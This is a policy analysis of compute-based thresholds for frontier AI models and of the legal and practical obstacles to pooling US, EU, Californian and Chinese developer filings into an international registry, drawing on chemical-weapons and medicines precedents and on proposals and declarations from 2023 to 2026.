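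Only forecasts are available for how many models now exceed the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its range for 2027 was about 10 to 80, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leader. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

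These counts depend on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. The Commission would do the same when one company develops both versions. A registry with a new entry for each release would be much longer.

Outside estimates are also rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers compute from a model's test scores. It checked this method on models with known compute and found it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the worked example, an error of that size would put the estimate at either 5 × 10^25 or 2.4 × 10^26. Researchers can spot a model above 10^25 this way, but near 10^26 they need the developer's own figure.

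### Checking a declared figure

A regulator has two things to verify: that the declared number is right, and that no large run is missing. The first is easier.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers calculate their compute twice, once from the chips' running time and once from the model's parameters and data. A large gap would be a reason to ask questions. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so modest gaps are normal. They would use the geometric mean of the two figures (the square root of their product) as the final estimate. In the worked example, a hardware estimate 1.4 times the formula's result would put pre-training at 1.2 × 10^26, already above California's threshold, while the geometric mean would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below it.

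Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave minor operations out of detailed tracking if together they came to less than 20 percent of the total. That works well for thresholds a factor of ten apart. But reinforcement learning is 18 percent of the total in the example, and leaving it out would bring the model's counted compute below 10^26 again.

The Commission adopted neither idea in its guidelines. Developers may use a single method, but they must record their assumptions. The study recommends that notices also include the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency and the basic design of the model. An official could then redo the arithmetic without seeing the model. Cloud companies could confirm some of this from their usage records, but the Commission may need new legal powers, or the companies' cooperation, to obtain those records.

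Missing runs are harder to find. The study's options include:

- making cloud companies identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power, as banks do to prevent money laundering
- keeping a database of large clusters and their owners
- looking for models that perform better than their declared compute would suggest
- protecting employees who report violations

Three of these work best across borders, since a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. According to the study, thorough verification probably isn't possible without new laws or international agreements. BIS's cluster reports would have been the start of a cluster database.

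Unusually strong performance is weak evidence that a company understated its compute, because the company might instead have found a better way to train.

### Does compute still track capability?

That ambiguity is the core of the criticism of compute thresholds, which better training methods weaken every year.

The critics have good examples, and Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They estimate that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model on example answers took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek later spent about 20 percent of R1's budget on training after the main run, which greatly improved the model's reasoning. They also cite researchers who raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Many models also improve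 their answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. None of the three regimes counts that compute, because it is used after training.

Spending more doesn't guarantee a better model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it much better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

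Defenders of compute thresholds reply that such examples show efficiency gains at a given size, and that companies have generally used those gains to build larger models. Small models that do well on one test also tend to lack the breadth of large ones, and later techniques still appear to depend on pre-training at sufficient scale. The alternatives, test scores and user numbers, come too late for a registry of training runs because they are available only after a model has been trained or released, respectively.

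Events in 2026 give the defenders some support. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, speculatively estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. If the estimate is roughly right, one of the most capable models of the year was also one of the largest, and it would have exceeded all three thresholds.

The criticism matters less for a registry than for a law that imposes expensive safety duties. Applying those duties to a harmless model does real damage, whereas registering it wastes an hour or two of someone's time. For a registry, missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and efficiency gains make that error more likely every year, which is a reason to set the threshold low.

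Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, so that regulators can focus their scarce evaluation experts on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would review the number twice a year. One option is to keep it at a tenth of the largest known run, which would be 5 × 10^25 if that run is Grok 4, or 1.3 × 10^26 using the forum's figure for Mythos 5. If Epoch's forecast is right, even a threshold of 10^26 will soon cover more models than they intend. But their case for a higher threshold is about evaluating models, and recording a model takes much less work.

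### Registering at the lowest line

A registry could avoid much of the mismatch by recording every model above 10^25 FLOP, with separate figures for pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, synthetic data, and compute inherited from an earlier developer. It would also need one counting convention, and the obvious choice is the BIS rule, which counts a multiplication and an addition together as two operations.

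In the worked example, California would add the first two figures and the Commission would add all four. If the United States revived BIS's rule, officials could decide whether the stages counted as one run and apply that decision to models already on the list. If a threshold changed, the entries would have to be sorted again, but no developer would need to supply new data. The list would stay manageable, since even 306 models by the end of 2028 is a quarter of the number of generative AI services that China had on file in October 2026.

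Developers may not want to supply the breakdown, because competitors could use the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning to infer where a company thinks the gains are. Erben and colleagues found that, among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information on its training methods and how it divided its compute. Training stages are also becoming harder to separate as companies train models continuously and use one model's output to train the next.

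The common line would not create a duty to file either. Only the EU asks for a compute figure, and that figure is a single total. The Commission can amend its guidelines without new legislation, so it could request the breakdown fairly easily. That would still leave out models not placed on the European market, and no American law described here covers those below 10^26.

The registry would need a separate field for distillation. The Commission doesn't count the parent model's compute, and adding it to the distilled model's total would be misleading, because dozens of models can be distilled from one parent. Linking each distilled model's entry to its parent's would be better, provided that the parent is also in the registry.

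A company worried about secrecy could report each stage as a range, such as 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 for pre-training. That would hide the 4 percent that determines the example model's status in California, so the state would have to ask the company for the exact figure. But the model would already be in the registry, whether its total was above or below 10^26.

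## Legal limits on passing filings abroad

Even if every government counted compute the same way, an international registry might receive very little, because the law limits where the offices that hold filings can send them. These limits depend partly on whether the recipient is another government or an international body, which has members and staff from many countries.

| Holder | To a foreign government | To an international body |
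|---|---|---|
| BIS (US) | Only if a senior official finds that secrecy would harm national defence | Same test, but harder to meet |
| European Commission | Allowed for regulators in countries with a confidentiality arrangement | No express permission |
| OES (California) | Not among the listed recipients | Not among the listed recipients |
| CAC (China) | Public list only, unless the authorities approve more | Same |

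The OECD publishes the reports it receives, so anyone can copy them.

### One official's decision in Washington

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, found in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers the answers BIS collected in January 2024. It protects any information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks to keep confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose this information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

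BIS applies the section through 15 CFR 702.3, a regulation that appears on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page. The regulation treats every survey answer as confidential and gives the Under Secretary who runs BIS the President's power to release them. That official could therefore authorise a transfer without asking Congress or the company.

Neither text has a separate rule for foreign governments or international bodies. An Under Secretary could plausibly find that a close ally needs to know about a dangerous training run. Routinely sending every filing to a body whose members include China would be much harder to justify.

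The Trade Secrets Act, a general criminal law, also forbids federal employees from disclosing companies' secrets unless another law authorises it. A valid release under section 705(d) would probably count as authorisation. But that section does not cover information that companies volunteer, for example under the 2026 access framework. An official would need the company's permission or some other legal authority to pass on such information.

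The Freedom of Information Act is less of an obstacle. Its exemptions let an agency refuse requests from the public, but they do not determine whether the agency may send a file to another government. They would matter more for entries received from other countries, which would want to know that U.S. agencies could refuse public requests for their data. The exemption for confidential commercial information should usually allow such refusals.

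Export controls apply to "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A model's name, compute total and training dates would almost never qualify, but a detailed description of its training methods might. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, so sharing filings with an international body whose staff have many nationalities is harder than sharing them with one allied ministry. US export rules already make some exceptions for international inspectors, including those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

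Section 705 could also lapse. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) described a House bill to extend them to 2031. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved the date to December 11, 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If Congress doesn't extend the powers again, lawyers could dispute whether section 705(d) still protects the old survey answers. The Trade Secrets Act has no expiry date and would still apply.

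### Foreign regulators, but perhaps not a registry, in the EU

The European Commission has the clearest permission to share. Paragraph 5 of the AI Act's *Article 78* lets it exchange confidential information, where necessary, with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). They must first have a bilateral or multilateral arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, has nearly the same clause, as a copy by the law firm Hannes Snellman shows.

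Even some friendly governments may lack a suitable office to receive the information. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but is not a regulator. The US has no general AI regulator, although the Bureau of Industry and Security might qualify through its work on export controls. California's Office of Emergency Services is a state agency, and it is unclear whether the clause covers state agencies.

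An independent international registry probably does not qualify, because it would not be an authority of any country. The Act's article on scope, in AGORA's copy, refers to a "third country or international organisation", so the drafters named international organisations where they meant to include them. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which explains the purpose of the confidentiality rules, mentions only cooperation between authorities at EU and national level.

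The word "multilateral" offers a possible way round this. Several regulators could sign one arrangement and run a shared database that only they could read. The Commission could then argue that putting information in the database was still sending it to regulators. The argument would be weaker if an independent secretariat could read the entries.

Paragraph 4 preserves the Commission's existing rights and duties to exchange information and spread warnings, including across borders. It might support an urgent alert about a stolen model, but it is a poor basis for copying every notice into a database.

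Article 78 also allows authorities, including the Commission, to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers under the Act, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for that purpose. The Commission therefore could not demand extra information solely for a registry. A registry would need to keep old entries to trace a model's history, so any arrangement would have to settle whether the registry could keep its copy after the Commission deleted the original.

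No arrangement that covers confidential AI filings appears to be public. The closest candidate is an agreement that the AI Office's parent department made with Singapore in November 2024. The summary in *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, published by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), mentions sharing expertise and best practices. MDDI's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* reaffirms the agreement and adds plans to discuss how to evaluate language models. Neither passage mentions developers' notices.

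Other agreements connect institutes that test models. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a deal with Britain to share information on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers how closely the AI Office and the British institute could work together, on a scale from collaboration to complete separation. Such contacts do not replace a confidentiality arrangement, but they could build the trust needed for one.

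### California's list of recipients

Under SB 53, OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not state that the list of recipients is complete, but a court would probably treat it that way, since naming them would otherwise serve little purpose. If so, OES cannot send a report directly to a foreign government or an international body.

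The summaries of risks from internal use have even stronger protection. The permission to share does not mention them, and OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

The US Constitution also bars states from making treaties and requires Congress's consent for an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, although courts have required consent only for agreements that threaten federal authority. In 2020 a federal court upheld California's link with Quebec's carbon market, which is a useful precedent for sharing a database across a border because both governments track emission allowances in a shared system.

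*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is a less encouraging case. California had required insurers to disclose policies they sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find them in a public registry. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with the President's policy of settling such claims through negotiation. An agreement between California and a foreign AI registry would be at similar risk if it conflicted with a federal policy on sharing AI information.

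A safer route is through the federal government. OES can send it an incident report, which federal officials could then pass abroad. Section 705(d) would not apply, because the company filed the report under state law, but the Trade Secrets Act still would.

### Approval from Beijing

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires officials to protect business secrets they learn in their work. It also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. The law does not define such bodies. The EU's AI Office investigates companies and can fine them, so it might count as one. In that case, a Chinese developer could need Beijing's permission to file a notice that EU law requires within two weeks.

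A registry without enforcement powers would probably fall outside that ban, but a separate rule requires companies to pass a security assessment by the CAC before sending "important data" to any recipient abroad. Important data is data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health, among other things. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important for this purpose unless the authorities have told them it is or published a notice saying so. A Chinese developer might therefore be able to send a compute figure abroad without an assessment, until an authority classified it as important.

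Sharing the CAC's own files could involve state secrets, which can include scientific and technological information. The revised state-secrets law of 2024 also protects "work secrets", internal government information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked. Officials can share state secrets with foreign partners if they have approval from higher authorities and a confidentiality agreement. China could therefore join a registry without first changing much of its law.

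### What chemical companies already report

American chemical companies already send sensitive business information to an international body through BIS. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires member states to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals with both civilian and military uses. US companies file their declarations with BIS, and the government sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

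The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality. The state that supplies information can mark it as confidential, and the OPCW uses three levels of protection: restricted, protected and highly protected. Staff can see only what they need for their work, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. Where verification allows, the OPCW must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns.

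Some declarations are also deliberately imprecise. Plants that make the least restricted group of listed chemicals report their output as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 200 to 1,000 tonnes. Inspectors learn the approximate scale of production, but a competitor who obtained the declaration would not learn the exact amount.

Congress made this possible in the implementing act of 1998, which protects companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests but expressly allows the government to disclose it to the OPCW and other member states under the treaty's rules. An official who wilfully leaks the information can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year under section 705(d).

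The treaty gives companies less protection against foreign governments than against the public. Member states, including rivals, can receive one another's industrial declarations. A chemical company can usually tolerate this because the declared tonnage does not reveal how its process works. AI developers may worry more about disclosing the dates of future training runs. The treaty also exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff leak confidential information, although a special commission can consider disputes between the organisation and a member state.

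### How medicines regulators share secrets

Medicines regulators have built a network of confidentiality agreements without a global treaty. A US regulation, 21 CFR 20.89, lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give confidential commercial information to a foreign counterpart. The foreign agency must first show in writing that it has the authority to protect the information, and promise not to release it without permission. The FDA must also have the company's consent or another permitted reason, such as a benefit to public health.

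The regulation defines foreign officials to include employees of international organisations that work to harmonise standards in the FDA's field. In the EU, the European Commission and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) signed a confidentiality arrangement with the World Health Organization in 2015. Legislators could extend Article 78 of the AI Act to such bodies by adding "international organisations" to paragraph 5.

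The FDA and EU authorities began sharing confidential information under a 2003 arrangement, but the FDA still had to remove trade secrets from its inspection reports. A 2012 US law allowed the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign governments that could demonstrate their ability to protect them. The FDA could send complete reports to EU authorities after the two sides signed a new commitment in August 2017, 14 years after the first arrangement.

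An AI registry could start faster if it asked for only a few fields, because the most sensitive material took up most of those years. But the FDA and the EMA also had a practical reason to persist, since each could rely on the other's inspections instead of repeating them. A registry that only collected entries would benefit regulators less, at least until they used it to find models that one of them had missed.

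### Consent, summaries and totals

Asking a company for permission, the simplest way around a confidentiality rule, does not work well under BIS's current regulation. Section 705(d) has no exception for consent, and BIS deems all survey answers confidential even if the company does not request confidentiality.

A related but more flexible BIS rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 701.5 Confidentiality*, covers a different report under the Defense Production Act and allows public disclosure once the company authorises it in writing. BIS could revise its survey regulation to stop deeming a few basic fields confidential when the company agrees to share them. Section 705(d) would then not protect those fields unless the company had asked for confidentiality.

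A company can also send the registry its own copy. Section 705(d) restricts the disclosure of information obtained under the Act but does not stop a company from disclosing its own facts. A national form could include a box that a company ticks to have the filing software send the name, compute and dates to the registry at the same time, which would save it a second filing. But a developer that wanted to hide a run could leave the box blank, so a complete registry would need a law making the copy compulsory.

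Non-confidential summaries would suit filings that mix secrets with ordinary facts. When BIS asked for comments on its 2024 rule, it told commenters in the Federal Register notice to supply a public version of any submission that contained business secrets. A developer could likewise write a second, public version of its filing that gives the compute as a range and omits the training method. BIS or the AI Office would have to check that the public version was not misleadingly vague.

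Article 52(6) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, already provides for a public summary of this kind, a list of models with systemic risk. Once the Commission publishes a name, a foreign government or a registry can copy it without an arrangement under Article 78.

Totals are less useful because there are so few developers. The BIS rule that allows disclosure by written authorisation also permits aggregate data in a report to Congress. But suppose three companies plan runs totalling 9 × 10^26 FLOP. A company whose own run will use 3 × 10^26 knows that its two rivals plan 6 × 10^26 between them. If it can estimate one rival's run from public information, it can work out the other's. A total for a large group would hide more, but it would not show which models exist.

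### Sealed entries

A company could also use a cryptographic commitment to prove that it had declared a run without revealing the details at the time. The company writes a short record with the model's name, compute and dates, adds a long random number, and puts the text through a hash function, a calculation that produces a fixed-length code. It sends only the code to the registry. If it later reveals the record and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the code matches, which it would not if even one digit of the record had changed.

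The random number is essential. A compute figure between 10^26 and 10^29 FLOP, given to two significant figures, has only 270 possible values. Combined with 365 possible start dates, that makes 98,550 possibilities. A spy who knew the model's name and the record's format could try them all on a laptop almost instantly. A 256-bit random number makes such guessing infeasible.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, could show that the hidden figure was above 10^26 without revealing it. If the company created the code itself, BIS would not have to disclose anything it had collected.

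However, a sealed entry cannot prove that the figure inside is true, and it is useless to a government that needs to know about a run now. It would mainly help after an accident, when investigators could require the company to open the record and then check whether it had declared the model on time. They would need legal power to do so, because the company could otherwise refuse or claim to have lost the random number.

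### Writing a new permission

A new statute would be more dependable than these workarounds, and Congress has recently written one that could serve as a model. The U.S. Code's *§ 4588*, in the same part of federal law as the Defense Production Act, covers filings about American investment in sensitive foreign technology. It generally keeps them confidential, but the Secretary may approve sharing them with allied governments where national security requires it and the recipients protect the information. It also permits disclosure to third parties with the consent of those involved.

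The allied-government clause would cover a foreign ministry but may not cover an international registry. The consent clause could cover both. For compulsory transfers, Congress should name the registry in law, as it did with the chemical weapons body in 1998.

In the EU, a treaty could solve the problem without an amendment to Article 78, because international agreements concluded by the EU bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. A treaty would also give the US government a firmer basis for handling Californian filings. But the US ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention more than four years after signing it, and took another year and a half to pass the implementing act. With a similar delay, developers would release several generations of AI models before the registry received its first compulsory entry.

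### Would a registry be worth stealing?

Developers and security officials have a serious objection to all these routes. A thief who steals a national filing learns about one country's companies, but a registry would bring different countries' filings together, and its security would depend on the least careful government with access. BIS itself called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive".

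International bodies attract spies and hackers, including the two that serve as precedents for sharing secrets. In April 2018, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked near the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. In December 2020, the EMA disclosed a cyberattack in which intruders obtained documents about Covid-19 vaccines, and some of the documents later appeared online.

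Defenders of a registry can reply that a few basic fields reveal very little, since nobody can copy a model from its name, compute total and training dates. Outsiders already estimate the compute of many released models, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Filings are not safe in national offices either. Hackers linked to China read the emails of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in 2023, a year before her department proposed collecting AI notices by email.

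The reply is convincing for models already on sale but less so for planned training runs. Suppose a registry entry shows that a company will use 5 × 10^26 FLOP between March and June. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a rival could estimate the compute cost at about $350 million and guess when the model might be ready. A foreign intelligence service would know when to look for newly trained weights, and also where if the entry gave the data centre's location.

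A registry could reduce these risks by leaving out locations, giving compute in ranges and recording only the quarter when a training run was due to start. The exact figures could stay with the national authority until the model's release. Safety test results and descriptions of security measures should stay there too, because they could help an attacker and are not needed to identify a model.

This would not satisfy an official who thinks a rival government should know nothing about American training plans. Better computer security cannot answer that objection, because it is about which countries receive the information. Allied governments could start a registry among themselves, but it would probably not cover China's developers. If China joined, the US would have to let the Chinese government see at least the approximate size and timing of American training runs, in exchange for similar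 information about Chinese ones.

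## Proposals for an international registry, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have mostly designed national registries and left the international part for later. The Carnegie Endowment published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hadfield then co-wrote a longer design with McKernon and colleagues (2024), and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. The two proposals agree partly because the same people worked on both.

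*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) contains the fullest plan for an international body. (The initials refer to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) Belfield wrote the plan in September 2024 and based it partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump had revoked by the time the paper appeared online in July 2025.

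### Before training or before release

Belfield proposes that companies notify their government before a frontier training run. Regulators might later ask for a risk assessment too, and might eventually require approval for each run, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biology experiments.

McKernon and colleagues decided against early registration. A developer cannot report test results for a model it has not trained, later fine-tuning may change the model's compute figure, and laboratories train many models they never release. Hadfield and colleagues set no date for registration, but they would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so developers would have to register before release.

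McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model can do harm before it is publicly deployed, for example if its developer loses control of it during testing. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was an accident of this kind. It involved an internal research model, which a registry of publicly deployed models would not have included.

### Which models

Hadfield and colleagues wanted a threshold slightly above GPT-4. Belfield puts that model's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have fallen between the current EU and American ones. McKernon and colleagues would register any model that meets one of four conditions:

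- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 10^14 training tokens
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model specialises in a high-risk area or demonstrably makes dangerous work there easier (the areas include biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication)

The token condition covers some models that the compute condition does not. By the European Commission's rule of thumb, training a model with 10^11 parameters on 10^14 tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below 10^26. The last condition probably covers a great many models now, because 10^23 FLOP is a small amount of training compute and hacking skills have become common among models.

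### What developers would disclose

Hadfield and colleagues asked for confidential descriptions of a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not for the model itself or the data files. McKernon and colleagues turned this short list into a detailed form.

| Subject | What the developer would report |
|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact |
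| Model | Family name, a unique name for each version, market status and deployment date |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can get the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, accurate to within 10 percent, and average active parameters |
| Training compute | Total FLOP including fine-tuning, to within 10 percent |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and types of data, but not their sources |
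| Architecture | General type, number of layers and major innovations |
| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters, and the name of any cloud provider |
| Security | Protection of the weights, data and source code |
| Tests | Methods and results of any evaluations the developer has already run |
| Use | Main purposes, other known uses and monitoring after release |

The margin of error for compute is much smaller than the 30 percent the European Commission allows. But a developer whose true total was 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP could still report 9.9 × 10^25, so a registry would put some models near the American threshold on the wrong side of it.

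McKernon and colleagues proposed that developers check their entries twice a year. They thought the quarterly schedule BIS proposed would put constant pressure on laboratories, while annual entries would go out of date. Their proposal would also let developers group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's previous best by 20 percent in parameters, compute or data, or scored much higher on a test of dangerous capabilities. Otherwise the developer would just add the new version's name. Five successive increases of 15 percent would double a model's compute without triggering a full entry, although the twice-yearly check should pick up the new total.

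Belfield lists four things companies should report, but does not set out a form: planned frontier runs, security measures, large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. The data centre item conflicts with the advice of McKernon and colleagues, who would not collect detailed hardware information, partly because it could help an attacker find a site. Belfield wants the reports because a government needs a way to look for secret training runs. National authorities could collect these reports and keep them out of a shared registry.

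### Customers, fines and chips

McKernon and colleagues propose enforcing registration mainly through customers. Each registered model would have a public identifier, which businesses would have to look up before using the model, much as a bank checks a new client's identity. Unregistered developers would lose sales and could also face fines based on their annual turnover.

This would suit an international registry, which would have no courts of its own, because each country could require the identifier in its own market. It would do little about a model that a developer keeps in-house, since there would be no customers to check.

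Belfield would restrict access to chips instead. Governments could stop a company that broke the rules from accumulating advanced chips. Under an international agreement, chip-producing countries would also stop exporting the chips to states without certified rules. The restrictions could affect in-house models too, because developers need the chips to train them. But the plan depends on a few countries, including the United States, using their control over chips to support an international agency.

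### An agency above the national authorities

Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. As one early step, the institutes would tell each other when a company planned to start training.

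At first, when a company released a frontier model, the agency would check whether the company had notified the responsible government. A yes or no from that government might be enough, so confidential filings would not have to be copied into a central database. But this check would miss unreleased models. To find those, Belfield proposes remote monitoring of chips and, much later, inspections of data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about 13 years to get its template agreement on inspections.

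Critics of the nuclear comparison argue that governments disagree about the danger, and that software is much harder to control than uranium. Belfield answers that frontier training needs enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, so inspectors would have something physical to monitor. This answer is convincing only while dangerous models require that much hardware. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan much less attractive.

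McKernon and colleagues suggest a lighter arrangement in which countries recognise each other's registrations, so a company could register once and satisfy several governments. In 2026, no one appears to have proposed going further and building an international registry from the filings governments already receive.

### The Call for Control

On September 21, 2026, the Call for Control asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It also asked for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.

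The institution could convene states without advance notice of training runs, because evaluators could discover that a finished model had crossed a capability threshold. Verification might require more information, because an inspector needs a list of frontier models to confirm that all of them have been tested.

The original list of signatories on the Finnish President's website has leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and named six major powers that had not signed.

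### The Paris Declaration

President Macron hosted the Paris meeting on November 9. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. According to the text on Government.nl, this could include risk assessments, stress-test results and methods for testing models.

Their commitment on incidents is weaker. They recognised the value of classifying incidents in the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones, including early warning signs. But they agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, although the text does not specify a recipient or a deadline.

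| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission's President | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
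| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Major absences | US, China, UK, France, Japan, India | US, China, Germany, India; Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |

The table uses the Call's original list and the Dutch government's Paris list of November 10. Both texts remained open to new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has an earlier Paris list of six governments and ten companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK were not yet on that list, but it included the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. The Élysée version names "verification" as an urgent priority, but the Canadian copy does not.

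Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, although the US government did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. For the purposes of a registry, that criticism is fair. The repository could eventually hold useful test results, but a company could honour the whole declaration without telling any government about its next training run.

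Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration requires developers to register training runs, announce planned runs, report runs in progress or disclose training compute. The Call does not mention training, and the Paris Declaration mentions it only once, where developers promise to have ways of shutting models down "including during training and internal use".

### Where the major powers stand

Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would watch AI closely through its own Justice Department. Earlier that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks and said that leading AI countries must share information about emerging dangers.

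Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, repeated Trump's position at the UN Security Council. He argued that countries should make their own rules and that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. The heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, disagreed with their government. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes them heading to the UN to ask for oversight.

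The US does cooperate with other governments to keep technology away from rivals and criminals. A week after the Paris meeting, Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported that the US and nine other governments had signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The others were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Such a group might one day share information about data centres or stolen models, but the declaration is meant to protect technology, which is a different purpose from keeping a register of it.

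The EU supports an international agreement. Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call as President of the European Commission, and leaders of eight member states also signed. However, the Commission is not on the Paris list, and the Call commits the EU only to exploring an institution, not to sharing the notices the Commission receives under the AI Act.

China is open to international oversight if it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Li presented it as a way to coordinate fragmented national rules and give developing countries a fairer share of the technology. The organization could host a registry, but Li did not propose one, and it is unclear whether China's openness to UN oversight extends to disclosing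 its companies' training plans.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. The US, China and India all belong to the G20, so the talks would at least include the three major powers missing from both the Call and the Paris Declaration.

### The minimum list of fields

The proposals by Hadfield and colleagues, McKernon and colleagues, and Belfield all require the same four kinds of information, either explicitly or because they could not work without it. Only two of the three include training data, and only two include security measures. The proposals differ on dates. McKernon and colleagues ask for the deployment date, while Belfield's advance notice implies a planned start date. Dates are a fifth field because a registry of training runs needs them.

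1. **Developer:** the legal name of the responsible company and a way to contact it.
2. **Model or training run:** a name and an identifier that stay the same across countries.
3. **Scale:** estimated training compute in FLOP, with the method behind the estimate.
4. **Capabilities:** known abilities and safety test results, which the developer adds once they exist.
5. **Dates:** the planned start and end of training, then the release date if there is one.

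## Whether today's filings could feed one registry

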